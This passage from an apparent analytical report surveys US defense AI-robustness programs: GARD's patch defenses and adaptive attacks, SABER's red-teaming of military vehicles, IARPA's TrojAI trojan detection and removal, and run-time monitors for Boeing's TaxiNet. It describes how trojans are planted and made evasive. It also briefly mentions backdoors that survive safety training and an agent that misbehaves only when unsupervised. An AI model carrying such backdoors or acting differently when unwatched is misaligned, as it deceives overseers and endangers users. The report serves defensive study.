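where γ is a tolerance chosen in advance, the blacked-out area covers the entire patch. With γ at 0.3 and a patch 100 pixels wide, the segmenter can get up to 3,000 pixels wrong. But the guarantee applies only if the patch has the expected shape and one of the expected sizes, and it does not cover an attacker who manages to confuse the segmenter more than that.

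The detector for everyday photographs scored 49.0 on untouched pictures, on a scale that combines how many objects it finds with how often it is right. A patch 100 pixels wide cut this to 14.4. With the defense, the score was 45.0, and on untouched pictures it stayed at 49.0. GARD's measure, the fraction of the loss that a defense wins back, would then be

(45.0 − 14.4) / (49.0 − 14.4) = 0.88.

That figure would beat GARD's second-phase target of 0.7 but miss the third-phase target of 0.95. The comparison is only an illustration, because DARPA intended defenses to face many scenarios and this figure covers one kind of attack on one dataset. Liu and colleagues also attacked the detector and the defense together, and report that the defense remained strong.

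They then tested the defense on APRICOT. After they traced the exact outline of each patch in the photographs and trained the segmenter on these outlines, the defense cut the attacks' success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. This is a large proportional drop, but more than nine in ten attacks had already failed without any defense. The test was also easier than one with an unfamiliar kind of patch would be, because the segmenter had been trained on patches from the same collection.

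Liu and colleagues used adversarial training of the detector for comparison, and each pass through the everyday photographs took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors. The segmenter is a much smaller network, so training it against attacks on itself took about eight hours in all.

### Why strong-looking defenses fail

Any score like the 0.88 above depends on how good the attack was. If the attacker targets the original model and ignores the defense, the defended model may look safe when it isn't. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which the tester redesigns to get around that particular defense.

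Researchers who re-tested published defenses got discouraging results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) searched the papers and source code of thirteen defenses for weak points and got past all of them, even though their designers had already tested them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine defenses that adjust the model or its input while the system is running, and found that none was significantly better than the fixed model underneath it.

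*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for detecting attacks too weak to evaluate a defense. The test slightly modifies each defended model so that a successful attack is certain to exist for every input, then runs the attack that the defense's designers originally used. If that attack fails on the modified model, its earlier failure to break the defense is not evidence that the defense works. The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen defenses.

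These results concern the field as a whole, and DARPA's public summary of GARD gives no scores for the program's own defenses. But they explain why so much of GARD's lasting output is testing tools. They also mean that while a testbed with a fixed library of attacks can show that a defense is bad, a good score may mean only that nobody has yet designed the right attack. DefenseScoop's (2024) report on the Pentagon AI office's adoption of GARD's technology includes an official description of the program that attributes the weakness of existing defenses partly to poor testing.

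### SABER's red team

A red team is a group authorized to act as the enemy and look for weaknesses. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), program manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, argues that the military knows AI can be attacked but not how an enemy might combine several methods to do real harm. DARPA's SABER program is meant to build a red team that can find out, and to establish a process that other military testers can copy.

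The case for field tests is similar to the lesson of APRICOT. In the laboratory, researchers usually control what a model receives and often know its inner workings. An enemy would first have to gain access, and then cope with weather, glare, movement and several sensors at once. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work. That seems right for a single attack method, but it is less clear for the combinations that worry Bastian, because few laboratories have tried them.

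Three groups take part. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one of them combines everyone's work into a shared toolkit. "Blue teams" supply vehicles they have already developed under other programs. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects, with contractors working beside it at the test sites. This team may include university-affiliated centers, federally funded centers and national laboratories.

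Attacks may reach a vehicle through its surroundings, sensors, software or training data, but they must work by disrupting its AI. Taking over the steering directly would be ordinary hacking and would not count. The program concentrates on models that interpret sensor data and excludes language models and other generative AI.

SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle as it navigates terrain autonomously. In the second, it tries to stop small helicopter-like drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to give DARPA a baseline for later results.

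Unlike GARD, SABER does not develop defenses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) told bidders that making the vehicles more robust was out of scope, although the blue teams would receive feedback. Fixing any weakness is therefore up to the vehicle's developers and whoever pays them.

SABER also separates builders from testers differently than GARD did. GARD barred its defense teams from running the testbed. SABER's government team helps develop the attacks, uses them and scores them. The most important separation is probably that the vehicles' developers, who have the strongest reason to want a flattering result, don't do the scoring. Still, the scorers have some interest in showing that their attacks work.

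### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA combines damage, time and cost in one number, AI red team effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so it falls as the attack does more damage. T and C are the time and money needed to produce and deliver the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. DARPA wants ARTE to exceed its level in the first experiment by 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

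Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In the first experiment, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and T and C are both 0.6, so ARTE is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The final target is 2.0. The red team could reach it with attacks that cut the vehicle to 40% of its speed for the same time and money, or by reducing T and C to 0.2 without slowing the vehicle any further. Counting time and cost makes sense because cheap, quick attacks are dangerous on a battlefield. But a 40% rise in ARTE doesn't show whether the attacks slow the vehicle more or only take less time and money.

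The comparison over time also can't separate the effect of the tools from the effects of practice and terrain. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools will assess vehicles better than a team without them. But SABER compares the team with itself a few months earlier, when it had less experience of the vehicle, and the plan includes more difficult terrain as the ground exercise goes on. Isolating the effect of the tools would take a second team that practiced for as long without them.

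Bastian also argues that the methods should carry over to new systems because the two vehicles differ enough in viewpoint, sensors and movement. Two cases are limited evidence for that. He eventually wants a software agent that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which attacks to try.

### The contracts

Lockheed Martin holds the largest known award. It is worth up to $4,699,075 over two years from February 1, 2026, for work in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, according to HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* (2026). BAE Systems has a contract for up to $3,888,370 over the same period (HigherGov, 2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE will develop techniques and tools for assessing ground and air systems, and that more awards may follow.

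In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. The employee-owned company leads the development of physical-world attacks, and its partner, Scientific Systems Company, brings experience with autonomous vehicles. The public descriptions of the Lockheed and BAE awards don't make clear which company, if either, is building the shared toolkit.

The three contracts total about $12.6 million. DARPA received 51 bids, so competition was stiff, even though the awards are tiny by the standards of a defense prime. Lockheed's contract covers its costs plus a fixed fee, and DARPA considered a fee of 8.6% to 9.6% reasonable. If the $4.7 million includes the fee, Lockheed would earn roughly $400,000 over two years. Knowledge of how to attack military AI and a place in later testing work may be worth more to the company than the fee.

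DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first contracts began about three months later, in February 2026. If the schedule shifted by the same amount, the ground exercise would have started in June, and three of its four experiments would have taken place by the end of November. No results appear to be public yet. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027.

### From public datasets to military vehicles

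Any researcher could download APRICOT and repeat a test as often as their computer allowed. SABER's contractors get only general information about a vehicle beforehand and may have to prepare on a substitute of their own. Each of the eight field experiments lasts about a week, and the red team will start with different amounts of knowledge to test how much an attacker needs. With so little time on the vehicles, an unusually wet week could affect average speed as much as a clever attack does. SABER's results should be more realistic than GARD's but will probably be less precise.

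Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. DARPA expected GARD's teams to publish freely, but SABER's contractors need Secret clearances for the field events and DARPA's permission to publish. The researchers were able to get past thirteen published defenses because they had the paper and source code for each. If SABER's red team overlooks a weakness, or credits its tools with a result that had another cause, few people outside the program will be able to tell.

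Draper defended GARD's openness by pointing to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. That argument is weaker for SABER. Cryptographers can examine a method for years before anyone depends on it, but SABER's vehicles could be in service within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER*. An enemy could then learn of a published attack before the developers had fixed the fault. Sharing more with cleared reviewers outside the program would provide some of the benefit of openness without that risk.

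The work also requires skills that few machine-learning groups have. GARD's teams needed theory, programming and a lot of computing power. SABER also needs people who understand manufacturing and printing, hacking or electronic warfare, and engineers who can make tools from different organizations work together in the field. DARPA told bidders that a team with only hacking skills could compete, because the agency would combine specialists itself, and that experience testing language models would have "some relevance".

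SABER's requirements limit who can bid. It accepts only American organizations, whereas GARD was open to foreign ones, and a lead bidder must be able to handle Secret material. DARPA set no quotas for companies or universities and said it would choose on quality alone. Universities could also join as subcontractors, but none is publicly named as a member of the three known teams. The other bidders' names are not public, so it is unclear whether universities lost, could not qualify or chose not to bid.

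## Companies and universities in IARPA's trojan detection program

IARPA ran its trojan detection program, TrojAI, largely in public, whereas SABER's findings may stay secret. Anyone could download the training data, follow the scores and enter a detector. IARPA launched the program in 2019 as a two-year effort and later extended it, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). The first challenge round was in June 2020 and the last in December 2024.

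The teams began with image classifiers and moved on to text models, object detectors, navigation agents and malware detectors. The program added large language models in April 2024. Detection was the main goal throughout, but the final year also included rounds on removing trojans, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

### Who worked under whom

The names on the leaderboard and in the program's final report show which universities worked under each of the four prime contractors.

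| Lead | University partners | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | UC San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County | Outlier tests on a network's last layer; repair by retraining or compression |
| ICSI | Entered under its own name | Statistics of model weights |
| Peraton Labs | Purdue, with Rutgers and later the University of Massachusetts; Indiana | Reconstructing triggers in images and text; finding hidden responses in language models; repair by forgetting |
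| SRI | Stony Brook; Boston University | Reconstructing triggers; classifiers that ignore the order of neurons; input filters; repair |

Universities supplied most of the teams' members and produced most of the results. The final report lists 30 results for trigger inversion, one of the two main approaches to detection. Purdue produced 12 and Indiana 8, both under Peraton Labs. SRI produced the other 10, probably with help from its university partners.

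The first nine rounds covered images and text. On the program's leaderboard, entries from Purdue and Rutgers had the best score of any single detector in six of them, measured on models that the evaluators had kept back. An entry under Perspecta's name alone (Perspecta is now part of Peraton) tied for first in another round, and ICSI won one. Some scores are missing for three of the nine rounds, so the exact count could change.

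Universities therefore produced most of Peraton's results in these rounds, but the company also did some research of its own. Its methods DUBIOUS and DBMAP make small changes to clean inputs and record how much a model's output normally varies. If an input produces a very different pattern, the software rejects it as possibly containing a trigger. SRI and ICSI also developed methods themselves, so prime contractors in this program did research as well as management.

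### Sealed tests

NIST's evaluators imagined an agency that has bought a finished model from an outside supplier and wants software to check it before use. To test such software, they built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The evaluators planted a trojan in an image classifier by adding a trigger, such as a red polygon, to some training pictures and changing their labels. The model learned to mistake one traffic sign for another whenever the polygon was present. The evaluators often put the same polygon on other signs and left those labels correct, so that the trojan would work on only one kind of sign. Some triggers worked only in a certain place or color, and others changed the color of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does.

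Other kinds of model allowed stranger trojans. One trigger made an object detector miss a single zebra in a herd but detect the rest. In a simulated driving task, a wheeled agent normally headed for a target and avoided an obstacle, but it headed for the obstacle when other moving objects flanked or followed it in a particular pattern.

NIST divided the models for most rounds into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models had trojans, and withheld the other two. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST's server ran each detector on the test models in an isolated virtual machine without network access, then posted the score. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test models. NIST could check for this with the holdout set.

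IARPA withheld the test models from the teams because it wanted detectors that worked without researchers, who could otherwise have examined suspicious models by hand. This took more software engineering than sharing the models would have, because research code often needs its author there to fix it.

Of NIST's testing partners, JHU APL and the SEI helped it study when the detectors failed.

### How NIST scored detectors

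A detector gives each model a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a trojan. NIST first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, a score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 2.3 and a score of 0.999 gives 6.9, although a user would probably reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their scores to avoid such penalties, and the program eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

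ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, the trojaned model scores higher in five, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1.0, and guessing gives about 0.5.

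ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. Users still have to choose the score at which to reject a model, and even a detector with a perfect ROC-AUC will raise false alarms if that threshold is too low.

### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weight analysis means searching the weights for signs of this change, usually without running the model. ICSI's version has four steps:

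1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or trojaned.
2. For each layer, compute statistics such as the largest, smallest and average weight, how spread out the weights are, and how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell clean from trojaned models using these statistics.
4. Compute the same statistics for a new model and run the classifier on them.

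UC San Diego's method is simpler. It is meant for trojans that send every kind of input to one chosen class. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. For the trojan to work, the chosen class has to accept features from all sorts of pictures, so large positive weights build up in its row. The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

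Q = (highest sum − next highest sum) / (highest sum − lowest sum).

If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 20, the gap between the two highest sums is 8 and the full range is 10, so Q is 0.8. If the highest sum were 13, Q would be 1/3. Clean networks also vary, so the researchers can set a better threshold if they have many known models to compare. There is less reason to expect an unusually high sum when a trojan affects only one kind of input.

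Weight analysis is often fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in one round of navigation agents and achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It scored 0.95 on question-answering models but only 0.75 on a difficult object-detection round.

One problem is that reordering the neurons in a layer need not change what a model computes. Models that start training from different random weights usually arrange their neurons differently, so the five-hundredth weight in one model may have nothing to do with the five-hundredth in another. Sorting each layer's weights by size raised the ROC-AUC of a simple linear classifier from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit-recognition networks. But sorting discards information about position, which is useful when all the models descend from the same public model. On one such group, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

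SRI designed classifiers whose output cannot depend on neuron order. These classifiers seldom led the rankings, perhaps because they also ignored layer order and mostly used coarse summaries of the weights.

ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. A trojan in a large model can consist of many tiny changes, each hard to distinguish from normal variation. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, which makes the effect of size alone hard to isolate.

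### Trigger inversion

A suspicious pattern in the weights does not tell anyone what the trojan does. Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the basic method is:

1. Choose a class of pictures and a wrong answer that a trojan might produce for it.
2. Add a trial patch to some clean pictures of that class.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of the wrong answer.
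4. Change the patch to raise that probability, while penalizing large patches.
5. Repeat until the patch works or progress stops, then try other combinations of class and wrong answer.
6. Flag the model if an unusually small or effective patch turns up.

With 100 classes, there are 9,900 combinations to try. Purdue's K-Arm saves time by working on one candidate answer at a time. It favors candidates whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks at random so that it can still return to those whose patches shrink slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods.

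Object detection is harder because one picture can contain many objects and the model evaluates many possible boxes around them. Several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change the labels of all the boxes at once, then focuses on the boxes that respond most. In the 2023 object-detection round it scored 0.93, compared with ICSI's 0.75.

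The two approaches did about equally well on some other tasks:

| Models | ICSI's weight analysis | Best result listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 (Purdue) |
| Navigation agents, fixed hazards | 0.99 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Navigation agents, random hazards | 0.95 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 (SRI) |
| Botnet traffic detectors | 0.72 | 0.71 (SRI) |

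SRI's published method for the navigation agents measures how small changes in what an agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. For example, a clean agent reacts strongly against lava in its path, while a trojaned agent may not. The method does not reconstruct a trigger, so the term "trigger inversion" fits the navigation results only loosely.

False alarms were a persistent problem because even a clean model may confuse two classes when someone adds a feature that distinguishes them. The paper on Ex-Ray, another tool from Purdue's group, compares this to two men who differ only in their noses, so that swapping the noses in their photographs swaps their identities. Ex-Ray checks whether a reconstructed trigger amounts to an ordinary difference between the two classes and, if so, treats it as natural. This improved the accuracy of several scanners by 2%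 to 41%.

An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. Researchers on Peraton's team developed GRASP, a way of planting a trojan so that testing patterns close to the trigger reveals less about it. GRASP evaded detectors based on trigger inversion without weakening the attack. Indiana's researchers argued more generally that a trojan is hard to detect when the model's altered task stays close to its original one. The distance between the two tasks depends on how often the trigger takes effect, how unusual inputs with the trigger are, and how much the outputs change.

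Neither approach is enough on its own. The Indiana team suggested using weight analysis, which takes little compute, to pick out suspicious models, then using trigger inversion to look for direct evidence.

### Overfitting and combined detectors

A detector may do well in one round because its makers fitted it too closely to that round's models. The evaluators tested for this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Detectors from Arm and UC San Diego did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Entries from Purdue and Rutgers generalized better to other rounds as the program went on.

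Some detectors had also memorized features of the training models. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from Purdue and Rutgers scored very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. Their next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. In the examples the evaluators examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have learned the test set through repeated submissions.

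Another set of experiments combined detectors by training a second model on their scores. In each of the first nine rounds, a combination beat every individual detector on the test models. The holdout models are a fairer comparison, because the evaluators had used test scores to choose which detectors to combine. On the holdout models, a combination came first in only five of the nine rounds. Two of the combinations did worse than a detector that scored every model 0.5, which has a cross-entropy of about 0.69.

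Combining detectors works best when they make different mistakes, but many of these made similar ones. The average correlation between their scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, probably because different teams' detectors had less in common. This is a good argument for funding several teams even when one is clearly ahead, whether companies or universities lead them.

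### Perfect scores on language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a word, unlike a pixel's color, can't be changed by small amounts. Purdue's group got around this in smaller text models by searching over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing the mixture toward one word.

Purdue's BAIT scans large language models for a trojan's hidden response instead of its trigger. It can do this because a model trained to give a fixed response after a trigger will often complete that response when given its first word, even without the trigger.

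BAIT therefore puts a candidate first word after many unrelated prompts and measures the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the prompts concern cooking, taxes and history, and the candidate is "Click", a normal model should continue in different ways. If the model assigns a high probability to the same next word every time, BAIT adds that word and repeats the process. A long sequence that remains likely after every prompt is a sign of a trojan. BAIT follows several possible sequences at once because a limited sample of prompts can make the right word look less likely than it is.

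BAIT scored 1.0 in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round and, without any adjustment, scored the same on a revised version. In a larger study of 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the researchers had adapted. Purdue's group had fine-tuned 110 of these models itself, about half of them with trojans, so the study is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than its size suggests.

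SRI also scored 1.0 in the April round, on a test set of only 12 models, by searching for sequences that a model had memorized unusually well. The trojans made this easier. One model had been trained many times on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", so it tended to supply the other two words when given "mercury".

The evaluators later planted subtler trojans. One made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The model could generate advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT searches for a response that stays much the same, so its success in April is little evidence that it would find a trojan like this.

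### Trojans that work only some of the time

SEI researchers examined another limit of the perfect scores. NIST had admitted trojaned models to the April round only if every trojan had an attack success rate above 95%, meaning that more than 95% of inputs with the trigger produced the hidden behavior. But if thousands of people use a model, or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly, a trojan that works one time in five could still do harm.

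SEI ran the four top detectors, each of which had scored a perfect 1.0 in the official round, on 12 models whose trojans worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was near chance. A perfect official score therefore did not guarantee good performance on models with less reliable trojans, though 12 models are too few to show how common such failures would be.

An earlier round on question answering gave a different result. NIST had required the trojans to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely the model's output matched the attacker's chosen answer. SEI tested the detectors on discarded models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Across all the detectors submitted by March 2024, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Weak trojans are therefore not always harder to find, and detectors for language models need to be tested on them separately.

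How an attacker trains a trojan also affects how easily it can be detected. SEI trained simple classifiers to recognize an active trojan from a language model's internal activity. Their average best score was 0.998 when the hidden response had come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The method is useful for understanding trojans, but it would not help a buyer find an unknown one, because the classifiers needed examples that contained the trigger.

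### Removing a trojan

The mitigation rounds asked teams to disable a trojan while keeping the model useful. NIST's main score was fidelity:

Fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀.

Fidelity is the proportional drop in the attack success rate after a repair, multiplied by the proportion of its accuracy on normal inputs that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 18%, the proportional drop is 0.8. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%, the model keeps 0.9 of it, so fidelity is 0.72. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

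SRI almost fully repaired trojaned image classifiers. Its software compared a model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrected activity that seemed to come from a trojan. The attack success rate fell to 7%, and accuracy stayed at 96% or higher. (The final report gives the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.) SRI had trained the correction software on 288 other traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, so it might not work as well on unfamiliar kinds of models.

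Other teams changed the model itself. SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its normal ability and the trojan, then trains it on the normal task again. UC San Diego set the last layer to a symmetrical arrangement that clean networks tend to develop, froze it, and retrained the rest of the model on a little clean data. Boston University tried blurring images, because triggers often contain fine detail that blurring removes.

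Language models were much harder to repair. By late December 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trojans still worked 66% of the time on average. An entry from SRI and Stony Brook reduced this to about 40%, but the models' MMLU score fell to 25%, the same as guessing on four-choice questions.

Program manager Kristopher Reese was more optimistic about distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He told AFCEA, an association for defense technology professionals, that it was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". The word "some" matters to a buyer who doesn't know how many triggers there are. Repairs also tend to lower accuracy a little, with no benefit if the model was clean.

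### The verdict on large language models

The program's final report concludes that defenses for large language models lag behind attacks. That seems right despite the perfect scores in April 2024, which came from a few models with reliable, repetitive trojans. Attempts at repair were much less successful. In February 2024, IARPA quoted Reese as saying that models were fairly easy to trojan but detection could be harder, "especially in larger models". He also thought the teams were showing that the problem could be solved.

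Research outside the program gives more reason for caution. In its survey of this research, the final report describes language models whose hidden behavior survived standard safety training. In some cases, training against attacks taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. In another experiment, poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later safety training.

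AI agents, which can use software and take actions, may undermine trigger inversion altogether. Researchers have demonstrated an agent that misbehaves only if it concludes that no person is supervising it. That conclusion is the trigger, so there is no patch or phrase to reconstruct. When evaluators ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, but the detectors might well have missed a trojan of this kind.

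## Assurance research on aircraft and vehicles that defense primes own

TrojAI's teams needed only computers and copies of the models. Researchers who want to show that a method keeps an aircraft safe eventually need an aircraft, pilots, an airfield, permission to run the test and a way to connect new software to the controls. Universities seldom have all of these, but Boeing and Northrop Grumman do, and they supplied test vehicles for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

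### The Assured Autonomy program

Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles that depend partly on machine learning. Under the usual standard for aviation software, developers must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests exercise all of the code. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that this fails for a neural network because the network's behavior comes from its training, so nothing in its code corresponds to a particular requirement.

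DARPA paid for methods of testing and verifying such systems before use, monitors that check them during use, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking safety claims to evidence. A fourth technical area supplied the vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the tests that ended the first phase, after 18 months of research.

| Vehicle | Evaluation lead | Suppliers of methods | Task |
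|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Boeing | UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Taxiing |
| Light military ground vehicle | Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Following a path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt, University of Pennsylvania | Inspecting a structure on the seafloor |

*Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), from a panel at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, contains the program manager's slides, which list other suppliers of methods, including Galois and Imperial. Some universities worked under companies. Collins Aerospace's team included Stanford, the University of Minnesota and the nonprofit Kestrel Institute. Collins is one of RTX's three businesses, so a subsidiary of one defense prime was testing its monitors on another prime's aircraft.

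A third party ran GARD's evaluations, whereas in Assured Autonomy the owner of each vehicle led them. Boeing had little reason to overstate how well other organizations' methods worked, but it also supplied the learned software that those methods were meant to make safe and wrote the main requirement for that software.

### Finding TaxiNet's failures in simulation

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental neural network for taxiing, used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. A hand-written controller turned these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

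Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in which TaxiNet broke this rule. Two of the five researchers were at Boeing. The others, at Berkeley, were not told which pictures Boeing had trained the network on, so they did not know where to expect gaps.

They used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that works in five steps:

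1. The researchers define a range of conditions. Here these were the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.
2. VerifAI chooses a combination and sets it up in a flight simulator.
3. TaxiNet steers the simulated aircraft for 30 seconds.
4. VerifAI scores how close the aircraft came to breaking the rule.
5. It can use the scores to choose further tests, and the researchers look for patterns in the failures.

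For Boeing's rule, the score is

ρ = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the centerline, in meters).

An aircraft whose largest deviation from the line is 1 meter scores 0.5, and a negative score means that it broke the rule. In the many tests where the aircraft started up to 8 meters from the line, the researchers required it to come within 1.5 meters in the first ten seconds and stay there.

TaxiNet managed this in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Some causes were easy to find. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light and about 1,450 meters along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

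TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the picture was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow comes into view shortly after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. A test on a real airfield could not have isolated the cause as clearly. They also replayed failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of TaxiNet's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all of those failures.

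Retraining helped a lot:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures from difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

But adding pictures of a problem did not reliably fix it. When the researchers trained the version with 82% success on extra pictures of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%. Even the best version usually strayed several meters there. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. The rates depend on the test conditions the researchers chose, such as starting angles of up to 30 degrees, so they do not predict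 how often TaxiNet would fail in normal taxiing.

TaxiNet became useful outside the original collaboration. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses it to test a method for proving safety properties, two of which came from the industry partner. Part of a platform owner's contribution is therefore a realistic problem that researchers can keep working on without an aircraft.

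### Checking the network while it runs

Retraining made TaxiNet's failures rarer but could not rule them out. Run-time assurance assumes that the network will sometimes be wrong. Conventional software monitors the vehicle, and if a check fails, control passes to a simpler function that engineers can verify.

For taxiing, the simpler function slows or stops the aircraft. Collins gave its system three independent ways to estimate the distance from the centerline:

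- **Satellite navigation.** The first monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS. The system normally prefers this estimate.
- **Conventional computer vision.** The second looks for the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial sensors.** The third adds up measurements of acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. It is for times when the other two are unavailable.

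Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume after slowing or stopping. One software component selects the estimate with the highest confidence, and another commands normal speed, slowing or a halt. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, along with a proof that the components meet those specifications. The proof does not cover the network or show that the sensors' error estimates are correct.

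Stopping on a runway can also be dangerous, so the system tries not to do it unnecessarily. It predicts where the aircraft would be by the time it had stopped. At speed v and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a.

Suppose an aircraft is 1 meter from the centerline, pointing 5 degrees away from it, and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. At 10 meters per second, it needs 25 meters to stop and ends up about 3.2 meters from the line. At 5 meters per second, it needs 6.25 meters and ends up about 1.5 meters away. Slowing down leaves more room for error and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

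Collins tested the monitors on networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network was trained only on morning images and had to steer in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the examples Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but he gives no failure rates.

Those rates matter because the chance of an unsafe run is

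P(network fails) × P(monitors miss the failure, given that it happened).

The best version of TaxiNet has a 14% failure rate. If one unsafe run in a million were acceptable, the monitors could miss only about 7 in every million failures. To be 95% sure of that from testing alone, researchers would have to see the monitors catch roughly 420,000 failures in a row. This is a good reason to want proofs as well as tests. It is also a reason to use different kinds of sensor, since glare that confuses the network may confuse a vision monitor too.

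Cofer mentions a more basic difficulty: engineers may not be able to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favorable case because GPS and a painted line can show where the aircraft should be. Even if those estimates are good enough to overrule the network, Cofer says the aircraft still needs it for performance and efficiency, since the monitors only have to keep the aircraft safe. That works when a crude check is enough to recognize danger. It would be much harder to write a monitor for a network that decides whether someone on the ground is a soldier.

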